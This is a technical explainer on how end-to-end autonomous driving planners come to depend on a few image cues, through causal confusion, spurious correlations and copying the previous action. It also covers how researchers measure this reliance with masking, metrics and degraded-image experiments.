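# Over-reliance on narrow input regions in autonomous driving planners, and how to detect it before deployment

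## How a learned planner uses its cameras, and what over-reliance means

An end-to-end planner is a learned model that maps a car's sensor input, usually images from several cameras, directly to a planned path. The path, or trajectory, is a short series of future positions (waypoints) for the car the planner drives, called the ego vehicle. These planners can suffer from over-reliance, where a plan depends so strongly on one small part of the images that losing or faking that part makes the plan unsafe. For example, if a planner brakes only when the brake lights of the car in front come on, a failed bulb can cause a crash.

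Older driving software is modular, with separate components for perception, localisation, planning and control. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) compares this design with end-to-end driving, where one model replaces all the components. Engineers can trace a fault in a modular system to the component that caused it, but each component passes its errors on to the next. An end-to-end model is optimised as a whole for the final task, but it is hard to find out why the car did what it did. For example, an engineer can look up whether a modular system's planning component received a braking car as input, but usually needs an experiment to learn whether an end-to-end planner registered the car.

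### From six images to a trajectory

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a good example because its stages are easy to tell apart. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats UniAD as a conceptual turning point because it arranged detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final goal of planning.

A frame starts as six photographs taken at nearly the same moment. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes the ring of cameras on the two cars that recorded the data for UniAD. The rear camera covers 110 degrees. The other five cover 70 degrees each and point 55 degrees apart, so neighbouring views overlap by 15 degrees and a cyclist near the edge of one image can also appear in the next. Each image is 1600 by 900 pixels, so the frame holds about 8.6 million pixels.

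An image network turns each photograph into features, which are grids of learned numbers that summarise the picture. An encoder then projects the features from all six cameras onto a single map of the ground seen from above, called the bird's-eye view, which replaces the six separate views. For this map, Hu and colleagues use a grid of 200 by 200 cells that reaches 51.2 metres from the car in each direction, with 256 numbers in every cell.

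Four modules use the map. One detects and tracks other road users, and another marks lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area. A third forecasts six possible paths for each road user, and a fourth forecasts which cells something will occupy over the next two seconds.

The planner also needs a navigation goal. *NAVSIM* (2024) defines ego status as the car's current speed, acceleration and navigation goal. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, 2024) lists UniAD's inputs as ego state and six cameras, and UniAD's navigation command is turn left, turn right or keep forward. The planner combines the command with a learned summary of the ego vehicle, draws on the bird's-eye map, and outputs six waypoints half a second apart, reducing millions of pixels to twelve numbers. In use, but not in training, a final step shifts the waypoints away from cells that the forecast marks as occupied.

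UniAD's planner uses the bird's-eye features directly as well as through the detected objects. Hu and colleagues plotted the planner's attention weights, which set how much each cell of the map contributes to the plan. Much of the weight fell on the goal lane and on road users in potential conflict with the car. In one scene the tracking module missed a fast car approaching the junction and a stationary car that was giving way, but the planner still gave both strong weights. Hu and colleagues count this as robustness, which seems fair, but it also means that UniAD's list of detected objects is an incomplete record of what its plans depend on.

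Many newer planners are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and text and output actions. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), for example, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general vision-language model, and dedicates part of the network to trajectories. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) describes two other designs: SimLingo outputs reasoning and action directly from a language model, while ORION uses a separate planner to decode the language model's reasoning features into actions. A VLA can also print a reason for its plan, but it still turns images into a trajectory, so an experimenter can test its reliance on parts of the image in the same way.

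### Imitation learning

Planners like UniAD learn by imitation. Training adjusts the model until its output resembles what an expert driver did. The most basic form is behaviour cloning, which minimises the gap between the model's plan and the expert's over a set of recorded drives. Atakishiyev and colleagues consider it simple and efficient, and good for easy driving but weaker in complex situations.

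UniAD's planning loss, which training minimises, has two terms. The first is the distance between the planned trajectory and the human driver's. The second, with a weight of 2.5, penalises overlap between the ego vehicle's future outline and those of other road users. Hu and colleagues compute the overlap at the car's true size and again, at lower weight, with the outline enlarged by half a metre and by a metre, so that near misses are also penalised.

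Both loss terms measure only the planner's output, not which regions of the image it relied on. If two things in the training images predict braking equally well, the loss does not favor the one that made the human brake. When a model relies on the other one, researchers call it causal confusion.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Open-loop testing scores plans on recorded drives. The usual score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned waypoints and the positions the human driver actually reached:

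ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ*‖

Here T is the number of waypoints, ŷₜ is the planned position at step t, and yₜ* is the human's position at that step. Hu and colleagues report a closely related score for UniAD, with errors of 0.48, 0.96 and 1.65 metres at one, two and three seconds, averaging 1.03 metres.

The measure is easy to compute, but it counts any departure from one human's choice as error, so a safe plan that passes a parked van a little wider than the human did scores worse. For example, when Hu and colleagues added a final step to UniAD that steers away from occupied cells, the collision rate at three seconds fell from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent, while the displacement error at one second rose from 0.44 to 0.54 metres.

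In closed-loop testing, the planner drives the car, and each new image depends on its earlier actions. A small steering error moves the car slightly off course, so the next image comes from a position the human driver never took, and errors can compound. This testing is done mostly in simulators because a failing planner could crash a real car.

Three test sets recur in the research:

- nuScenes consists of 1,000 real scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with labels twice a second. Its makers built it for detecting and tracking objects, but it became the common open-loop test for planners, as Li (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, notes.
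- NAVSIM stands between open and closed loop. The planner receives one real frame and commits to a four-second trajectory, which a simple simulation then plays out against the recorded traffic.
- Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, with 220 short routes that cover 44 kinds of situation.

NAVSIM's builders wanted harder scenes than nuScenes offers, where about three quarters of the scenarios are simple straight driving. They discarded scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading. In what remained, that baseline's score fell from 79 to 22 per cent, while human drivers scored 95. *NAVSIM* computes the score as

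NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC falls to zero for an at-fault collision with another road user, and DAC falls to zero when the car leaves the drivable area. Either event sets the whole score to zero. The rest of the score is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress along the route. Bench2Drive's driving score similarly multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

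In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results across these tests. Among seven planners, displacement error had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the Bench2Drive driving score. A negative correlation is expected, since smaller errors should go with better driving, but with seven planners one of this size could easily be due to chance. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score. The NAVSIM score correlated much more strongly with the driving score, at 0.90 across eight planners. UniAD came last of those eight on both tests, and its driving score of 45.81 was about half that of the best planner, SparseDriveV2.

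Even a closed-loop score can be a poor guide to what a planner takes from its cameras. On ten Bench2Drive routes, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers toward the next point on the route. It scored 48.57, against 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD, another end-to-end planner. The scores are close partly because Bench2Drive's default controller often replaces the planner's steering with an angle toward the route point. When the researchers switched that off, UniAD's score fell to 19.76 and VAD's barely changed. Ten routes make a small sample, but UniAD lost more than half its score.

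### Measuring reliance

An experimenter has to change the input to find out what a plan depends on. A plan's reliance on an input region is how far the trajectory moves when the experimenter removes or changes only that region.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, write this down for six-camera planners. They cut the images into small patches and take a set of patches S. With ŷ as the plan from the full images, they compute two quantities:

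necessity of S = ‖ŷ(everything except S) − ŷ‖

sufficiency of S = −‖ŷ(only S) − ŷ‖

High necessity means that the plan changes a lot without S. Sufficiency near zero, its maximum, means that S alone nearly reproduces the plan.

In an invented example, a car travels at 10 metres per second behind another car whose brake lights have just come on. The planner brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so its six waypoints lie 4.5, 8, 10.5, 12, 12.5 and 12.5 metres ahead. When the experimenter paints over the brake lights, the planner holds its speed, and the waypoints lie 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 metres ahead. They have moved by 7.5 metres on average, and the last has moved by 17.5 metres. If painting over a shop sign moves them by only a few centimetres, the plan depends on the lights and hardly at all on the sign.

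The calculation is the same as for ADE, except that the planner's own first plan replaces the human trajectory. The test therefore works on any frame, including one where the original plan was bad. However, a large change in the plan does not prove a fault, because it should change when a pedestrian disappears from the road.

Removing one region at a time can miss cues that convey the same information. If the brake lights and the shrinking gap are each enough to make the planner brake, hiding either one changes little, and both look unimportant until the experimenter hides them together. Keeping only one region and removing the rest catches some of these cases, which is a good reason to measure both sufficiency and necessity. Yang and colleagues give another reason, which is that a region with high sufficiency and low necessity may be redundant background, while one with low sufficiency and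 high necessity may just reflect a generic disturbance to the image. A patch used to hide a region can change the plan simply because it looks unlike anything seen on a road.

An experimenter can also divide the input by type of information instead of by region. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the planner's camera images with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. These features contain static information, such as the road layout, but no dynamic information, such as the current traffic or the phase of the signals. Any ability the planner keeps after the swap therefore cannot depend on seeing the current traffic.

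### Narrow reliance and wrong reliance

Reliance is narrow when a small part of the input accounts for most of the plan, and broad when the influence is spread across many parts. Either kind of reliance can involve parts that are relevant to safe driving or parts that are not.

| | Relevant evidence | Irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow reliance** | The car brakes for the lead car's brake lights. | The car brakes for a roadside mailbox. |
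| **Broad reliance** | The car slows at a junction because of the signal, the queue ahead, the crossing traffic and the people at the kerb. | The car slows because the light, the trees and the brick fronts resemble a street where the training drivers went slowly. |

The mailbox planner could have learned to rely on mailboxes if they often stood near places where drivers stopped in the training data. It would drive well on those streets. The brake-light planner may rely on an equally small region, perhaps a few hundred pixels in one camera, but a human driver would look there too. A measure of concentration alone cannot distinguish these two planners, and it would miss the planner in the bottom right cell, whose reliance is wrong but spread over all six images.

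Yang and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean concentration itself, because they consider a plan based on little visual evidence sensitive to occlusion and disturbance. The heuristic, as they call it, is sensible, but it combines two faults that need to be treated separately.

One fault is relying on a valid cue with no backup. Brake lights and a shrinking gap are both good evidence that the car ahead is slowing, and a sound planner can use either. The test is to hide the lights, leave the gap visible, and check whether the new plan is still safe. The planner may brake a little later than before, but it fails if it drives on at full speed.

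The other fault is dependence on an invalid cue. To test for it, the experimenter adds a mailbox to a clear road or removes one, and the plan should not change at all.

Both tests are needed because each can miss a problem that the other catches. If a tester removes the mailbox from an otherwise clear road, the planner drives on safely, so a tester who checks only for safety after a removal would pass the planner. When the lead car's brake lights come on, the planner brakes, as it should, but that doesn't show what it would do without them.

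The backup test is harder to score when a valid cue has no substitute in the scene. On an empty road at night, for example, a red signal may be the only evidence that the car must stop. If the test hides that signal, no planner can tell that it is red, and the most one can ask is that the car approach the junction slowly. Testers therefore need to establish what other evidence a scene contains before they hide anything, because what counts as a pass depends on it.

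## How training teaches a planner to depend on a few cues

An imitation loss scores only the planned path, so a planner can learn to depend on a few cues, sometimes the wrong ones, while the loss keeps falling.

An invented example shows how one valid cue can crowd out another. A planner predicts braking strength as a weighted sum of two signals, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. When the car ahead slows, its brake lights give x₁ = 3 and the shrinking gap gives x₂ = 1, since bright red lamps alter the image more than a slightly larger car does. At other times both signals are zero. The expert's braking y is 1 when the car ahead slows and 0 otherwise. With a squared-error loss, each training step changes each weight in proportion to

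(y − ŷ) · xᵢ

which is the remaining error times the strength of the signal. If both weights start at zero, w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂, and the error reaches zero at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The lights then supply 90 per cent of the braking and the gap 10 per cent. With no error left, the weights stop changing. If the bulbs fail, the planner brakes at a tenth of the right strength, although a rule based on the gap alone (w₂ = 1) would have fitted the data perfectly.

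Real planners are more complex than this sum, but the factor (y − ŷ) appears in the gradient of a squared-error loss for any network. Once the planner can predict the expert's actions well from one cue, this factor is small, so training does little to teach it a second.

The same thing can happen with a spurious cue, something that accompanied the expert's action in the training data without causing it. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states that a policy can learn a shortcut when the shortcut is easier to learn than the causal feature, even if the causal feature predicts the action better. Suppose every stop on a street is for pedestrians, and a mailbox is in view at 95 per cent of the stops. Once the planner has learned to stop when the mailbox is in view, the training signal to rely on pedestrians comes mainly from the other 5 per cent.

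### Causal confusion

Causal confusion, a term from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), means mistaking a correlate or an effect of the expert's action for its cause.

The paper's example is a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the lamp is lit almost exactly when the driver is braking, so a model can get a low loss by braking when the lamp is on. When the model drives, the lamp comes on only after the car brakes, so the model never starts to brake. A second model with the same architecture, trained with the dashboard masked out, has to use a pedestrian in front of the car as its cue to brake, and it drives well.

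De Haan and colleagues built working versions of the lamp thought experiment in five simple control tasks, three of them Atari games. They trained some policies with the expert's previous action added to the input, shown in the games as a small symbol on the screen, and others with that action left out or replaced with noise. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and every policy reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. Showing the previous action cut the score from 15.0 to −4.0 in Pong, from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown and from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro. In Pong, the policy with the symbol played worse even though it had the lower error on held-out data.

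They also reproduced Dequan Wang and colleagues' driving results from the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than one that did not. But when driving, the policy with past positions scored 145 on distance and had 6.5 collisions, while the other scored 269 and had 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot.

Giving a policy more input can make it worse, because it can then learn rules that fit the recordings but fail when it drives. For example, if the input shows the car's own brake lamp, the policy can learn to brake when the lamp is on. In the recordings, the lamp depends on the expert's braking. Once the policy drives, the lamp depends on the policy's own braking and no longer carries any information about the road.

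The paper's remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs cause the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues first trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs switched off. Each subset is a guess about the causes, and n inputs allow 2ⁿ guesses. In the Atari games, where they summarised each image in 30 numbers, that makes about a billion. They then searched for the best subset either by asking the expert what to do in states where the guesses disagreed most, or by letting the policy play and recording its score. Playing raised the scores to 11.6 in Pong and 66.3 in UpNDown, but only to 32.4 in Enduro. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. For a car, the policy has to do this trial driving in a simulator, and an image of a street is harder to divide into separate causes than an image from Pong.

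### Context as a common cause

The mailbox differs from the dashboard lamp because braking does not cause mailboxes. The two go together because both are common near crossings. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, draw this as a causal diagram with three arrows:

C → S, C → Y, S → Y

C is the scene context, such as road layout, weather and traffic density. S is the scene as the planner perceives it, and Y is the plan, which is the expert's plan in the training data. Context influences both what is in view and what the expert does, so S and Y can be correlated even when S has no effect on Y.

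Imitation fits P(Y | S), the probability of a plan given what is in view. A safe planner needs P(Y | do(S)), the probability of the plan if someone set S by hand and left the context alone. The two differ only in how they weight the contexts:

P(Y | S) = Σ_c P(Y | S, C = c) · P(C = c | S)

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_c P(Y | S, C = c) · P(C = c)

The second line is the adjustment formula. It uses each context's overall frequency instead of its frequency among scenes that look like S.

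In an invented set of 1,000 frames, let S be whether a mailbox is in view and C whether there is a crossing.

| Context | Mailbox | Frames | Frames with braking | Braking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Yes | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Crossing | No | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| No crossing | Yes | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| No crossing | No | 760 | 38 | 5% |

The expert brakes in 82 of the 200 frames with a mailbox, or 41 per cent, and in 58 of the 800 frames without one, or 7 per cent. A planner that fits these rates brakes far more often near mailboxes. Crossings make up 20 per cent of all frames, so the adjustment formula gives

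P(brake | do(mailbox)) = 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.14

The sum for do(no mailbox) is the same, because within each context the braking rate is the same with and without a mailbox. Putting up a mailbox would therefore not change the expert's braking.

A planner that detected the crossing itself would gain nothing from using the mailbox as a cue. But a planner may still learn to rely on the mailbox if it is easier to detect than the crossing, for instance where the crossing's paint has worn away.

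*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a valid cue. If other cars brake mostly at intersections in the training data, a planner may learn to slow for intersections. It then slows at empty ones and reacts too late to a braking car elsewhere. According to the paper, the main obstacle to using the formula is that nobody has a full list of the contexts that matter. Its retraining method replaces C with clusters of the planner's own features.

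### Coincidences that hold everywhere

Comparing environments, such as different cities or kinds of weather, can expose some spurious cues. Suppose a second city has just as many crossings but places its mailboxes at random. The braking rate near mailboxes is 41 per cent in the first city but 14 per cent in the second, while the rate at crossings is 50 per cent in both. A method that looks for stable relationships would keep crossings as a cue and reject mailboxes.

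If every city puts its mailboxes beside crossings, the rate near mailboxes is 41 per cent everywhere, and the mailbox looks as stable as a true cause. Guo and colleagues call this a global spurious correlation. An auditor who measures how strongly the plan depends on the mailbox, and how much that dependence varies between environments, would wrongly conclude that the mailbox is a true cause.

In the extreme case, mailboxes appear at every crossing and nowhere else. The two middle rows of the table are then empty, and the adjustment formula requires braking rates that nobody has observed. More recordings from the same streets would not fill those rows.

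The missing information has to come from outside the recordings. One source is an experiment, such as placing a mailbox on an open road and watching whether the expert brakes. Guo and colleagues instead use physics to estimate, from an object's position, speed and type, whether it could affect the car's path. A mailbox on the pavement could not affect the path, no matter how often drivers braked near one.

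The main advantage of this physics-based estimate is that it does not depend on how often things occurred together in training. However, it requires the perception system to locate the object correctly, and it leaves out traffic law. A red signal does not physically block the car, so an auditor would also need the rules of the road to recognise that the signal matters.

### Copying the previous action

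The expert's previous action is another cue that accompanies the current one almost everywhere. Wen, Lin and colleagues named the resulting failure the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily infer past actions from its inputs. Two successive images can be enough for this, because the change between them shows how the car was moving.

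Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, recorded twice a second. A policy that repeats the previous action gets one of the 120 frames wrong, the one where the light turns green. A policy that responds to the light but gets 2 per cent of the frames wrong makes two or three errors. The copying policy has the lower error, but on the road it never leaves the light. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) calls the rare frames where copying fails changepoints. They are often the frames that matter most for safety, as when a pedestrian steps out and the car has to brake.

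The causal diagram also covers this case. The context C is the previous moment, which influences both what the cameras show now and what the expert does next.

Wen and colleagues tested for copying in six simulated robot tasks. They trained a separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. If the imitator copies, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six tasks. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. The imitator earned a reward of 293, while the expert earned 1,780.

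But policies that received only the current frame did even worse in five of the six tasks, including Hopper. Past frames contain useful information as well as the shortcut, so adding them does not always make a policy worse.

Wen and colleagues then penalised the policy for keeping information about the previous action that was not needed to choose the next one. In Hopper, one version of this method had about ten times the error of the ordinary imitator on held-out expert data, yet earned a reward of 683, compared with the imitator's 293. This is strong evidence that a policy with lower imitation error can behave worse. They had not yet found a significant improvement with image inputs, which driving planners use.

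A recent drone experiment shows how persistent the shortcut can be. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a camera-based policy on about 5.5 million frames of an expert flying through simulated forests. The policy's median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions.

To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Swapping the previous velocity command changed the new command by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. When Lee withheld the previous command, the policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead.

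Lee next tried DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert labels the resulting situations. After the learner makes a mistake, the expert's label differs from the learner's last action, so copying that action does badly on those frames. One round raised success to 21.1 per cent of 180 missions, and further rounds did not raise it more. The policy still copied its last command on expert frames. Withholding both the last command and the velocity finally made the policy use the image, but that policy completed only 13.3 per cent of missions, so copying was not the only problem. Lee trained each version once, so small differences between them mean little.

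Some policies have the opposite weakness and depend too little on their past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that predict an action directly with diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action. The direct policies copied their previous actions, while the diffusion policies' actions depended on previous actions much less than the expert's did. However, generating actions from noise does not guarantee that a policy won't copy. Lee's policy does this with a related method called flow matching, and it copied heavily. One likely reason is that it received its last command directly as an input. *BPP* (2026) adds that a long history can also contain irrelevant patterns over time that are unrelated to past actions.

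### Whether more data removes shortcuts

Collecting ten times as many frames from the same streets would not change any rate in the mailbox table. But more data can help if it includes exceptions, such as mailboxes far from crossings, or if the policy was overfitting a small sample.

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the second effect. They trained nearly 200 robot policies with different lengths of history and amounts of data. With half the usual data, longer histories hurt performance in two of the three tasks that a short history can solve. The drop in performance shrank as they added data, and in one task it was no longer statistically significant at twice the usual amount. The network design also mattered, and one common design largely failed with long histories. The researchers suspect overfitting,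 and they note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion explains such failures in diffusion policies.

Rebalancing the training data can help even when it leaves less data. In an experiment in *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement occurred more often with one background colour. The researchers estimated which demonstrations contributed to failures and removed half of the set. The policy trained on the remaining, more balanced half succeeded 84 per cent of the time.

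### Whether reinforcement learning removes shortcuts

Reinforcement learning lets the planner act and rewards or penalises it for the results. A planner that waits for its own dashboard lamp before braking will crash, and the penalty discourages that rule. The method is less certain to remove the mailbox shortcut, because the mailboxes still stand beside the crossings in a realistic simulator.

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) present reinforcement learning as an answer to causal confusion. They let a planner drive in photorealistic 3D reconstructions of recorded drives, and kept imitation as a second training signal so that it would still drive like a human. Its collision rate was a third that of planners trained by imitation alone, but a collision rate does not show which cues a planner uses. The four penalties in the reinforcement learning are for hitting a moving object, hitting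 a static one, straying from the expert's route and pointing in the wrong direction, so a needless stop beside a mailbox on an empty road would trigger none of them.

The computation required is another limit on reinforcement learning. *OPTED* (2026) notes that nobody has yet demonstrated it for end-to-end planners at the scale superhuman driving would require, partly because the simulator has to render camera images at every step.

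Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tested copying more directly, using planners that receive maps and the positions of road users instead of camera images. They kept each car's recent history the same and changed its destination, so continuing as before would often be wrong. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised the share of completed routes from 30.8 to 49.6 per cent and cut the share of cars that got stuck from 44.7 to 1.3 per cent. But collisions rose from 15.6 to 22.3 per cent, and departures from the road rose from 8.9 to 26.8 per cent.

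A bias from earlier training can also survive reinforcement learning. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained vision-language models to explain how an accident could have been avoided before choosing to stop, slow down or keep their speed. In one model, this raised accuracy from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent when it should stop, but lowered it from 59.3 to 45.1 per cent when it should keep going. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with explanations was still 24 points better at stopping than the one trained without them, and was now 23 points worse at keeping going. The bias came from language, so this is only indirect evidence about visual cues. But the reinforcement learning objective penalised moving far from the earlier model, and the same kind of penalty could preserve a visual shortcut.

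## How missing or misleading cues turn into unsafe plans

A planner that depends on a few cues can produce an unsafe plan when one of them is missing or when something irrelevant looks like one. If a cue is missing, the usual danger is that the car keeps driving when it should brake. A misleading cue can also make the car brake or swerve for no reason.

### When a valid cue goes missing

Low sun, dirt on the lens, a passing van or a dead camera can hide the brake lights of the car ahead, and a failed bulb won't light at all.

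In a planner like UniAD, the loss can affect every later stage. The image network still outputs features for that part of the picture, but they now represent glare or mud. The encoder projects them onto the bird's-eye map, where the cells around the car ahead may resemble empty road, or nothing in the training data. The detection module may then miss the car or misjudge its speed. The planner still outputs six waypoints because it cannot omit any. In most training frames with no visible hazard, the human driver kept going, so the planner will probably keep going too. At 10 metres per second, the self-driving car travels 5 metres every half second.

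UniAD's final step, which shifts waypoints away from cells forecast to be occupied, offers limited protection. The forecast comes from the same bird's-eye map the planner uses, so if the planner misses a car, the forecast may miss it too.

Degraded images can make the perception module less confident. For example, it might give a real car a detection probability of 0.95 in clear weather but 0.6 in fog. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, use this loss of confidence to adjust planners while they run. They warn that pushing a model toward confident outputs can make it confidently wrong, so they add a check that compares where the planner predicted its own car would go with where it actually went.

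Planners often hit objects they have detected. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that, across four planners, detected objects accounted for 71 to 85 per cent of collisions and undetected ones for 10.6 to 20.7 per cent. An engineer who checks only the list of detected objects would therefore miss most of these failures. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of failure in a vision-language-action model (VLA), whose visual features reveal an obstacle ahead although its plan brakes too late.

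### How much protection several cues give

A small invented calculation shows how much a planner gains by spreading its reliance, and when it gains nothing.

Suppose one planner takes its whole braking response from a single image region, with weight 1. Another takes it from four regions, with a weight of 0.25 each. Each region is unreadable in 5 per cent of frames, independently of the others. The expected loss of braking is the same for both:

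one region: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05

four regions: 4 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.05

The one-region planner loses all its braking in 5 per cent of frames, while the four-region planner does so in about 6 frames in a million (0.05⁴). However, the four-region planner loses at least some braking in 18.5 per cent of frames (1 − 0.95⁴), compared with 5 per cent for the one-region planner.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much room the car has. Suppose it is travelling at 10 metres per second toward a stationary car, and full braking is 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the braking strength. If the unreadable regions stay unreadable throughout the stop, as they would with dirt on a lens, the four-region planner gives these results:

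| Unreadable regions | Share of frames | Braking left | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5% | 100% | 12.5 m |
| 1 | 17.1% | 75% | 16.7 m |
| 2 | 1.4% | 50% | 25 m |
| 3 | 0.05% | 25% | 50 m |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0% | Does not stop |

With 20 metres of room, the four-region planner hits the car only when two or more regions are unreadable, which happens 1.4 per cent of the time. The one-region planner hits it 5 per cent of the time. With 15 metres, losing a single region causes a crash, so the four-region planner crashes 18.5 per cent of the time, more often than the one-region planner.

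Relying on several regions is therefore different from having a backup. With a backup, the planner would brake fully if any one of the four regions showed the stationary car, and it would fail only in the 6 cases in a million when all four were unreadable.

The backup rule makes the planner more vulnerable to misleading cues. If each region independently gives a false indication of a stationary car in 1 per cent of frames, the one-region planner brakes unnecessarily in 1 per cent of frames. The planner with the backup rule brakes unnecessarily, and at full strength, in 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent, of frames. The planner with four weights of 0.25 also reacts in 3.9 per cent of frames, but usually at a quarter of full strength.

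All these benefits depend on the regions failing independently, but fog or glare can obscure all four at once. If fog causes every loss, the four regions disappear together in 5 per cent of frames, and every version of the planner loses all its braking in those frames. Even if fog hides all four regions in only 0.5 per cent of frames, total loss is at least 800 times as common as it would be with independent failures.

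Brake lights and a shrinking gap to the car ahead are different cues, but a dirty front lens can hide both. An engineer therefore needs to count separate causes of failure as well as the input regions the planner relies on. *PRIX* (2025), which introduces a camera-only planner, acknowledges that the design is vulnerable to bad weather, occlusion and sensor failure.

*PriorEye* (2026) supplements the planner's camera input with stored street images of the car's location, which are unaffected by faults in the car's cameras. In one example with degraded camera images, the planner GTRS-Dense drifted toward the edge of the road, while the version with stored images stayed in its lane. Corrupting the stored images instead had little effect on the plan, as is desirable for a backup. These are selected examples, though, and a stored image can show where the lane runs but not whether the car ahead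 is braking.

### Experiments with degraded images and missing cameras

Fang and colleagues measured the effect of degraded images on real planners. They used software to add severe fog, snow or random noise to nuScenes images, then compared the resulting plans with those from clear images. The table gives the average displacement error and collision rate for five of their planners.

| Planner | Clear | Fog | Snow | Noise |
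|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m, 1.61% | 5.77 m, 5.38% | 7.69 m, 6.58% | 5.29 m, 5.13% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m, 0.29% | 1.03 m, 0.32% | 1.18 m, 0.97% | 1.38 m, 0.95% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m, 0.07% | 0.63 m, 0.12% | 0.97 m, 0.44% | 0.80 m, 0.31% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m, 0.08% | 0.62 m, 0.12% | 1.03 m, 0.40% | 0.77 m, 0.29% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m, 0.18% | 0.64 m, 0.36% | 0.64 m, 0.53% | 0.65 m, 0.25% |

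The same fog more than tripled ST-P3's collision rate but barely changed UniAD's, which more than tripled in snow. The nuScenes validation set has only about 6,000 frames, so a difference of 0.03 percentage points is about two frames and means little, but the collision rate increases in snow are much larger.

CoIRL-AD's results show why displacement error is a poor indicator of unsafe plans. In snow, its displacement error rose by one centimetre while its collision rate nearly tripled. A small sideways shift or a slightly late stop can cause a collision without adding much to the average error over thousands of frames.

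With noisy images, the online adjustment removed an average of 30 per cent of the increase in collisions across six planners. On UniAD, a version that used only the check on the car's position reduced the displacement error but made collisions slightly more common. Most of these tests were open-loop. In one pair of closed-loop runs in Bench2Drive, UniAD with degraded images sideswiped a car that was cutting in, while the adjusted version finished the route without a collision, but one pair is too few to show that the adjustment reliably prevents collisions.

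When fog changes a plan only slightly, as it did with UniAD, enough of the scene may still be visible, or the plan may depend too little on the images. Cercola and colleagues tested the second possibility by blanking the cameras of Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model, in 120 recorded clips. This shifted the plan along the road only about a tenth as much as removing the record of the car's recent motion did. The cameras had relatively more influence on the plan's sideways position. A plan that changes little when the cameras are masked is therefore not necessarily robust, because a planner that makes little use of its cameras will also react too little when a pedestrian steps out.

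Results from tests that remove some of the cameras are similarly hard to interpret. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) describes a test in which language models that accept images answer questions about multi-camera driving videos. With only the front view, the overall scores of four of the models fell by 15.1 to 17.0 points. Scores fell most on questions about tracking objects and combining views, but several models still scored above 95 on planning questions.

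The paper concludes that the models were guessing plausible answers from general driving knowledge. The front view alone may also have been enough to answer some planning questions. Either way, a test made of such questions would not reveal that a model could no longer detect a cyclist beside the car. This is indirect evidence about planners, which output trajectories rather than answers to questions.

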